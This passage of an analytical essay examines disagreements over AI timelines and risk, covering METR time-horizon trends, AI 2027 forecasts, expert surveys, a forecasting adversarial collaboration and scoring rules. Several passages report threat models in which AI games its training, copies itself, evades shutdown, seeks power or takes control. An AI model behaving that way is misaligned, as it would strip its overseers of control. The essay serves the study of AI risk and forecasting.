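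At that rate, task lengths grow tenfold each year. By November 2027 the best models would be doing tasks that take a person seven weeks of work, and a year later, tasks that take sixteen months. The rate is better established than the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is right, an error of that size changes when models reach a given length by only about four months.

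Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passing through the two-to-thirty-minute range would have seemed to improve faster than they did. Today's best models are well beyond that range, so this effect can't explain why the trend has continued.

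The more serious doubt is whether results on checkable tasks predict results on other work. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can quickly mark a choice of research direction. METR included some open-ended tasks in its November tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

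Estimates of the gap between AIs' performance on benchmarks and in real work vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AIs can complete easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as those they can complete in METR's tests. For ordinary work inside AI companies, it puts the length at a half to a third of METR's, a gap that doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the gap is growing.

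A fixed gap would matter less than these figures suggest. If the task lengths AI can handle in real work stay 33 to 41 times shorter than on the benchmark but grow at the same rate, they will reach any given length about a year and a half later. That delay is enough to make a forecast of 2027 wrong, but a forecast of 2045 requires the gap to keep growing. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing at OpenAI covers only June to October, so it is still unclear whether that growth will continue.

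### From the laboratory to the economy

Ord told Wiblin that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might be like the brightest graduate of the year. It could take an entry-level job in any field and would learn faster than anyone else. But it couldn't run Apple yet, because that requires knowledge of the company's culture and relationships that people build over many years. Ord guesses that the delay before it could do senior work might be six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait for some kinds of experience, such as living through a business cycle.

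This delay is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay of 10 November by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, so they expect delays at two stages.

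Slow adoption would delay some of the events in the first table far more than others. Remote work can't be fully automated until almost every employer has changed how it operates, but an AI company can automate its own research by persuading only its own staff, who seem keen. In surveys that Lifland and colleagues cite in their August forecast, Anthropic's employees raised their estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Even if they exaggerate, they have clearly adopted the tools quickly. Late adoption by banks and hospitals is therefore a good argument for Erdil's date but does little to undermine Kokotajlo's.

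The evidence from inside AI companies also doesn't separate adoption from ability very well. If staff mostly give AI short tasks, that may be because it fails at long ones, or because staff haven't yet learned to describe long tasks well enough for it to succeed. In the second case, the delay in adoption could end quickly.

### Would agreement about dates settle what to do?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave three days of talks in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Mowshowitz, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a takeover might be possible within 6–12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved greatly.

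Christiano's warning combines a forecast about capability with a claim about how AI will behave. He expects AI to become capable enough to take control soon, and he worries that it would try to, because training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people. He thinks models are already learning to game the grading. Someone could accept his dates and reject his claim about behavior, or think he is right about training but ten years too early.

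Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with Christiano partly about timing, since they expect AI's effects to arrive at the pace institutions change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. An automated laboratory in 2027 would therefore confirm much of Christiano's forecast without changing their minds about the danger, because they would still need evidence that such a system could gain power over the outside world. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

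| | Timing | Danger | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Takeover possible within a year, high risk within three | AI that has learned to game its training takes control | Pause until alignment and security are much better |
| Kokotajlo's group | AI researchers likely to be replaceable in 2027 | Companies can't yet align such an AI, and China could probably steal it | Pause or slow the whole industry, then make an international agreement |
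| Ord | Median 2038, but possible within months | Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe or legitimate | Moratorium on superintelligence |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Capabilities soon, effects at the pace of institutions | Society is unprepared for a powerful technology | Reform institutions and build resilience |

Someone with a late median can still favor acting now, as Ord does. His median is about a decade later than the dates Kokotajlo's group now gives, yet he also wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause suggests that work will resume automatically, while someone would have to make the case for lifting a moratorium. His later dates make him more hopeful about getting one. If progress is gradual, he expects increasingly capable systems to make the danger visible, and he thinks the United States and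 China could then agree to limits that look unrealistic today.

For Christiano, the urgency of a pause depends on when takeover-capable AI will arrive. If he came to expect it in 2045, he could reasonably want alignment research first and a pause later if that research failed. For Kapoor and his colleagues, earlier dates would strengthen the case for starting on resilience at once, but much of that work takes a long time. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a reform that takes five will be too late unless something delays the AI. A pause would give the resilience work time to take effect, so people who are unsure which side is right have some reason to support both. The main reason not to is that a pause would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small.

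### What happened to AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its co-authors include Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten and Eli Lifland. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and the group wanted to fill that gap with a plausible story.

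Many news outlets reported AI 2027 as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The authors had written in the introduction that they were "depicting one of many possible futures", and in November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, not their median estimate. The misreading was understandable, because the title included the year and the authors also wrote in the introduction that the scenario was their best guess and that their goal was predictive accuracy. Ord expects critics to dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes without incident.

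In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in, and in August to 70–90%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90%, it would begin between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029.

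Kokotajlo's forecasts also moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it had moved to November 2027.

Using METR's later report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7, that speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. The August figure of 70–90% covers many kinds of progress, while the new one covers only how much AI is helping one company's research, so the two don't contradict each other. The new figure is also much less certain. The same method gives a factor of 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top, and at 1.2 the lead could disappear.

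The subtitle of the November update is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". After a year and a half of explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year, the group has again put it in a headline without a probability. The text says only that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives the 35–65% range for AI that can automate all white-collar work. If neither has arrived by the end of 2027, people who read only the headline will think the forecast was wrong, but the probabilities in the text justify moving only some way towards the sceptics. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between two forecasts, one giving a 50% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 and the other 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the reader should still give the 50% forecast about a one in three chance of having been the better one.

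That calculation holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group assumes this in its forecasts, but calls for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If companies agree to one early in 2027, it will be hard to tell at the end of the year whether the forecasts were right.

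## How can the two sides find out what they disagree about?

Forecasters of transformative AI often disagree because they have different events in mind. They can also give different answers about the same event depending on the wording of the question. The best evidence of this comes from the large surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have run since 2016.

The 2016 survey randomly assigned researchers one of two questions about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of this, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. The two groups' answers should have matched, but at a constant hazard rate, a 30% chance within 40 years puts the median date about 78 years away.

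Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Two people could therefore cite the same survey for dates 69 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions were about what machines could do, not about when employers would adopt them. One possible reason for the gap is that researchers reached the question about all occupations after answering questions about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

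### Three months and six months

People also tend to ignore the time frame of a question. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of this by the psychologist Barbara Mellers. She asked some forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 15% and 24%.

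The ordinary forecasters' answers together imply that Assad's regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months but, if it survived them, less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. They were probably judging whether Assad would fall and paying little attention to when, although their answers could make sense if a decisive battle were due in the first three months. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of 15% in the first three months and 11% in the next three, which is much easier to believe.

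Someone who would give a 40% probability for any time horizon is estimating whether the event will ever happen. Comparing that number with another person's ten-year forecast won't show whether the two disagree about timing. Asking each person about several horizons side by side would help them see when their own answers are inconsistent.

### A vote mistaken for a probability

Even professional survey designers can lose track of what they asked. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published results from a panel of AI experts. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that could outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks.

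*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had answered a different question. They had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of events. titotal shows why this matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling it rapid if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. This expert should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. Predicting the panel's share of votes raises the same problem, and the best answer also depends on how the institute scores it.

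Nobody knows how many experts worked this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster who took part later admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its wording and said the error affected none of its main findings, but it defended the question. It wanted one that it could score in 2030 by counting votes, because people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal accepted that a survey needs some questions with checkable answers, but thought this one should have come after a direct question about what the experts themselves believed.

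Another criticism concerned the choice of scenarios. In the slowest one, some homes would have robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. The critic thought even this was very unlikely, and suspected that calling it the slow case pushed all the answers towards faster progress. Defenders replied that an expert who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but the choice of scenarios could still have influenced the answers, because people often take the middle option as a hint about what is normal. Measuring this effect would require a survey that gave some experts a slower set of scenarios.

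### Five numbers each

Two people can avoid most of these problems with a short exercise. Suppose Fiona says an AI catastrophe is coming soon and Hugo says it is a long way off. They first try to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and find that Fiona meant a disaster that kills a million people while Hugo meant human extinction. They settle on an AI system causing at least a million deaths within a year.

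Without seeing the other's answers, each then writes down the probability that this will happen within 1, 3, 10 and 30 years, and that it never will. They convert the cumulative probabilities into average yearly hazards, using the same formula as for the Taiwan forecasts.

| Horizon | Fiona: chance that it has happened | Hugo: chance that it has happened | Fiona: yearly hazard since the row above | Hugo: yearly hazard since the row above |
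|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 years | 4% | 3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| **10 years** | **30%** | **10%** | **4.4%** | **1.1%** |
| 30 years | 50% | 35% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Never | 40% | 40% | – | – |

Almost all of their disagreement is in the ten-year row. They also give different figures for 30 years, but only because Fiona's is already higher by year ten. After that they expect nearly the same danger each year. Nor do they disagree about whether it will ever happen, since both give "never" 40%. (The chance that it happens after year 30 is whatever is left over, 10% for Fiona and 25% for Hugo.)

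They should now ask what Fiona expects to happen between years four and ten, rather than argue about whether AI is dangerous. Perhaps she thinks AI companies will have handed most of their decisions to AI by then, and Hugo thinks they will take longer. That is a narrower question, and they can look for evidence on it.

Before relying on their numbers, they should each check them by naming the year by which they think the event has an even chance of happening. Fiona's table puts her median date 30 years away. If she would have answered 15 years, she has two conflicting forecasts and needs to choose between them.

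The last step is to write down the lead time and the stakes. Suppose Fiona and Hugo are considering an international inspection scheme that takes five years to set up. If the hazard is constant within each period, the chance that starting now instead of in ten years would help is 23% on Fiona's figures and 12% on Hugo's. If both think the extra cost of starting now is 15% of the loss averted, Fiona should start and Hugo should wait, so the ten-year row is worth arguing about. If they think it is 5%, both should start, and they can postpone the argument.

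If the scheme took ten years to set up, the figures would be 11% for Fiona and 14% for Hugo. Hugo would then have slightly more reason to start at once, as Ben did with the slowest precautions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

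The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts thought human extinction from AI this century was much more likely than superforecasters did. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not understood the arguments, so the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

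The participants discussed their reasoning online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change at least one side's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or a tiny economy, for at least a million years.

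| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that March. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

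Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because at the end each side listed the best arguments for the other side's view, and the lists mostly matched what the other side would have said. It is also fairly common for people in adversarial collaborations to keep their views. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

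One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this should worry the concerned side. If an argument can't persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, the reader wrote, it is probably not strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. The reader's point would be more convincing if the superforecasters had earned their reputation on similar questions. Most evidence of their skill comes from geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

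### Which questions would narrow the gap?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and worked out how much closer or further apart the two could expect to be once the answer was known. The table gives the median across these pairs.

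| Question (by 2030) | Concerned: chance of yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Expected change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| A robot can assemble a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year or more | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
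| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% smaller |
| AI writes and deploys better AI software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 1.6% smaller |
| The computation needed to match the best AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% smaller |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% smaller |
| Governments enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 1.5% larger |
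| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

The best crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Readers can't add the rows to get a larger total, because many of these events would tend to happen together and nobody asked how participants would react to several at once.

The calculation for one pair shows why the figure is so low. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will barely move, leaving them further apart. If it doesn't, Yael's will fall to 19.4%. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find them and Yael 31.5%, and the researchers used a figure in between, 22%. On a logarithmic measure of disagreement, the expected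 gap shrinks by 5.35%, which they convert to 1.2 percentage points. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about one point.

Going by her own probabilities, however, Yael should expect no narrowing of the gap on average, because her estimate today already equals the average of her two possible later ones, as it should. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the possibility that Blake is right to think the finding less likely than she does. A good crux is therefore a question whose answer would change at least one person's mind, and on which the two people's probabilities are very different.

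Another pair, Flint and Riley, had such a question. Flint, a sceptic, gave METR's finding a 1% chance, and Riley gave it 55%. Riley's estimate of catastrophe would be 35% if METR made the finding and 24% if it didn't. The same question should close 23% of their gap, more than four times as much as for Blake and Yael.

People can also end up further apart when they disagree widely about how likely an event is. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that prominent alignment researchers would become much less worried, which would have cut Riley's estimate of the risk from 30% to 15%. Claire, a sceptic, gave this a 1% chance and would have ignored it anyway. If it doesn't happen, as Claire expects, Riley's estimate will rise to about 34%. Each side was far more interested in whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether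 superforecasters would become more worried.

The sceptics could never have learned much from short-term questions. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance should expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, for the same reason that limited how much alarm Eva could expect to feel. The questions also covered only seven of the 77 years to 2100.

The participants' predictions of their own reactions may not be reliable either. One question asked what they would think if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 37% after ten minutes' thought, but at 17% after about an hour on a similar question. The second figure is lower than the group's estimate without any such incidents. Several concerned participants also lowered their estimates when politicians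 began paying attention to AI, although the group had mostly said new policies would make little difference. The figures in the table are therefore better for finding topics to discuss than for predicting how far apart the groups will be in 2030.

On one longer-range question explicitly about timing, participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median estimate was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest sceptical estimate was below the lowest concerned one. Yet settling this question wouldn't settle the argument about risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control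 such AI well enough to profit from it.

### "Soon" or "eventually"?

At a participant's suggestion, both groups also estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm in the next thousand years. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group. These estimates are close, which makes it look as if the groups disagree only about the near-term risk.

But the thousand-year question covered more than the question about 2100. Besides extinction, it counted AI halving the human population or reducing average well-being to below four out of ten. So the estimates for 2100 (20% against 0.12%) and for the next thousand years (40% against 30%) differ in both the event and the time horizon. The groups also estimated the chance of the wider set of harms before 2100, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

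| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 to 1 |
| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 to 1 |
| Any of the severe harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 to 1 |

Including disasters short of extinction brings the two sides' estimates much closer as a ratio, but slightly further apart in percentage points. Extending the time horizon brings them closer on both measures. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether AI would cause extinction or a lesser disaster. Many sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Once the question includes lesser disasters, most of the remaining disagreement is about timing.

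The groups' answers for each period make this clearer. The yearly hazards below are rough because each figure is a separate median and the sceptics' figures add up to more than 100%.

| Period | Concerned: chance of severe harm | Sceptics: chance of severe harm | Concerned: yearly hazard | Sceptics: yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
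| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% | – | – |

Before 2100, the concerned group sees more than five times as much danger each year as the sceptics do. In the following century, the sceptics see about three times as much as the concerned group, and the difference is larger after 2200. The concerned participants seem to expect a single dangerous transition, after which humanity will either have suffered the harm or be fairly safe. The sceptics spread the danger over centuries. One of them, James, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the three centuries after this one.

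Both groups think powerful AI will probably arrive this century, though they could still differ by decades about when. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. The groups disagree about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy what it had built.

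This is much the same disagreement as the one between Kokotajlo's group and Kapoor and his colleagues, who expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as institutions change. It also suggests that the 2030 cruxes mostly focused on the wrong questions. Most were about what AI would be able to do, or how governments and researchers would react. For the sceptics, a more informative question might be how long a company takes to let AI make an important decision once AI can make it better than people.

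Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that no forecast could settle. Sceptics tended to think human extinction unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong, while concerned participants tended to reason that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants distrusted comparisons with earlier technologies. The two groups could still compare their forecasts, which were more alike over a thousand years than over 77.

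The project did not take the last step of the exercise, which is to ask about lead times and costs. The answers might have surprised both sides. One sceptic said that policy should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as for a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". The median sceptic put the chance of such a disaster before 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. If many sceptics agreed with the one quoted here, the two groups could have supported many of the same precautions without agreeing on a forecast.

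### Disagreements on a podcast

Few people will spend eight weeks arguing with their opponents. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said in public. They used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026.

The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and picked out pairs of premises that could not both be true. The researchers call such a conflict a root disagreement if it would remain after the others were settled.

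On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI's effects on human relationships. In the other pairs, both sides could be right. On relationships, for example, an optimist might say that an AI companion can relieve loneliness and a pessimist that human company is better.

For each topic, the researchers compared the causes of disagreement with what the guests talked about. Facts made up 39% of the premises in arguments about existential risk but only 19% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements, and causal claims made up another 40% of the root disagreements. In the debate about jobs, forecasts accounted for almost half of the root disagreements. In both debates, values made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises, but they may have made up a larger share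 in the debate about relationships.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about existential risk disagree mostly about how AI will develop, not about what would be desirable. They note that the adversarial collaboration suggested the same. Their evidence on values is weaker than it looks, because guests left over 40% of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers found few faults in a sample of the arguments the models extracted, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. The guests were also mostly technical people, who may argue about values less than politicians or voters do.

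The "forecast" category also mixes disagreements about whether something will happen with disagreements about when. The paper's main example, a comparison of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, involves both. LeCun thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually, so people can develop countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that a single failure could be final. The models traced four of the two researchers' other disagreements to one question, whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

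That question compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of safety work, so a date for superintelligence would not answer it. If safety measures take thirty years to develop, even LeCun's gradual progress could be too fast, and if they take two, a much faster pace might be safe. Neither man said on the podcast how long he thought safety measures would take, and they would need to compare their estimates of that as well as their dates for superintelligence.

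## What can test a timing forecast before the event?

Fiona gave an AI catastrophe a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and Hugo gave it 10%. They can start comparing their forecasts before any catastrophe happens, because each also gave a probability to every year passing without one. If nothing has happened after t years, each is scored on the probability they gave to that, which is 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the probability they gave to a catastrophe within t years. If a catastrophe does happen, each is scored on the probability they gave to it happening in that period.

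A logarithmic score turns this credit into points. Each person scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so 100% scores zero and anything lower scores less. In base 2, a one-point lead means the leader gave what happened twice the probability the other person did, so an observer should double the odds in the leader's favour. The score also rewards honesty, because people can expect to do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

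| What has happened | Fiona's probability for it | Hugo's probability for it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe after 3 years | 96% | 97% | Hugo by 0.01 points |
| No catastrophe after 10 years | 70% | 90% | Hugo by 0.36 |
| No catastrophe after 30 years | 50% | 65% | Hugo by 0.38 |
| A catastrophe between years 4 and 10 | 26% | 7% | Fiona by 1.89 |

After thirty years without a catastrophe, an observer who began undecided should be only 57% confident in Hugo's forecast. That confidence grows slowly because both forecasts gave a high probability to what happened, which is also why quiet years were slow to separate Ana's forecast from Ben's. Fiona gave a 70% chance to ten years without a catastrophe, so she expects her forecast to trail for a long time even if she is right. A catastrophe would put it well ahead at once, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

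Scores separate forecasters faster when each person forecasts many events. If Fiona and Hugo disagreed in the same way about ten unrelated events and none had happened after ten years, Hugo would lead by 3.6 points, which corresponds to odds of about twelve to one in his favor.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few people have published enough dated predictions to be scored like this. One who has is the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On 1 January 2018 he made a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In his first review, Brooks (2019) explains that he predicts an event will happen "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He colours a prediction green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

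In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his 2018 predictions had held up well, though he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He had predicted that people would agree on the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. Large language models became the generally accepted next big thing in 2023, and the key paper had come out in 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be.

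He compares his record with twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. If the executives had given each forecast an even chance and a sceptic had given it 10%, the odds in the sceptic's favour would be about 39,000 to one, assuming the eighteen forecasts were unrelated. But they all depended on the same technology, so they were closer to a single forecast. A single failure would make the odds only 1.8 to one, so the right figure is somewhere between the two.

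Brooks also judges his own predictions. He said that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major American city before 2032. By the start of 2025 Waymo, a Google company, had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. His case is reasonable, since the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But a forecaster who judged the service by what passengers could do would say he was about eight years too pessimistic.

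In mid-2026 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* judged seven predictions before their dates had arrived. For example, Brooks had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. This time he was willing to count Waymo's cars. Waymo planned to be in ten by the end of 2026 and would have had to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, so he marked himself right. Nineteen predictions remain open, none due before 2030.

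A "no earlier than" prediction can be far too optimistic and still be marked correct. Brooks said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". Someone who had said 2040 would also have been marked correct. If both had given a probability for each year, a logarithmic score would have ranked the second person higher.

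### Early signs

People can also test a forecast by looking for signs that should appear well before the event. In the talk *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, the researcher Benjamin Tereick recommends using such signs to get better at forecasting the distant future. The participants in the adversarial collaboration were looking for signs like these when they listed their cruxes.

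Suppose Fiona is 95% sure that AI will pass a certain exam within four years and Hugo is 80% sure. If AI passes, the odds should move towards Fiona by a factor of less than 1.2, because Hugo expected it to pass too. Now suppose Fiona gives a 60% chance that AI companies will let AI make most of their decisions within four years, and Hugo gives 15%. If that happens, the odds should move towards Fiona by a factor of four, and if it doesn't, they should move towards Hugo by a factor of about two. The second sign is far more useful, provided that both of them gave these probabilities because of their views about the catastrophe. If Hugo merely knows less about AI companies, the sign tests that knowledge rather than his views about the catastrophe.

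In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied to a post that gave a greater than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Their reply, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven signs. They offered to bet that no more than one would appear by 1 January 2026, or by 1 January 2030 at different odds. Barnett later explained what was wrong with most of the signs.

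| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A company spends $1 billion of computing, or 10^30 calculations, on training one model | The existing trend would have got there in about three and a half years |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
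| AI scores over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding test | A program could pass the tests without being correct |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Someone he relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot washes and puts away dishes reliably at close to human speed | Probably as hard as he had thought |
| Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, and the technology was already quite good |

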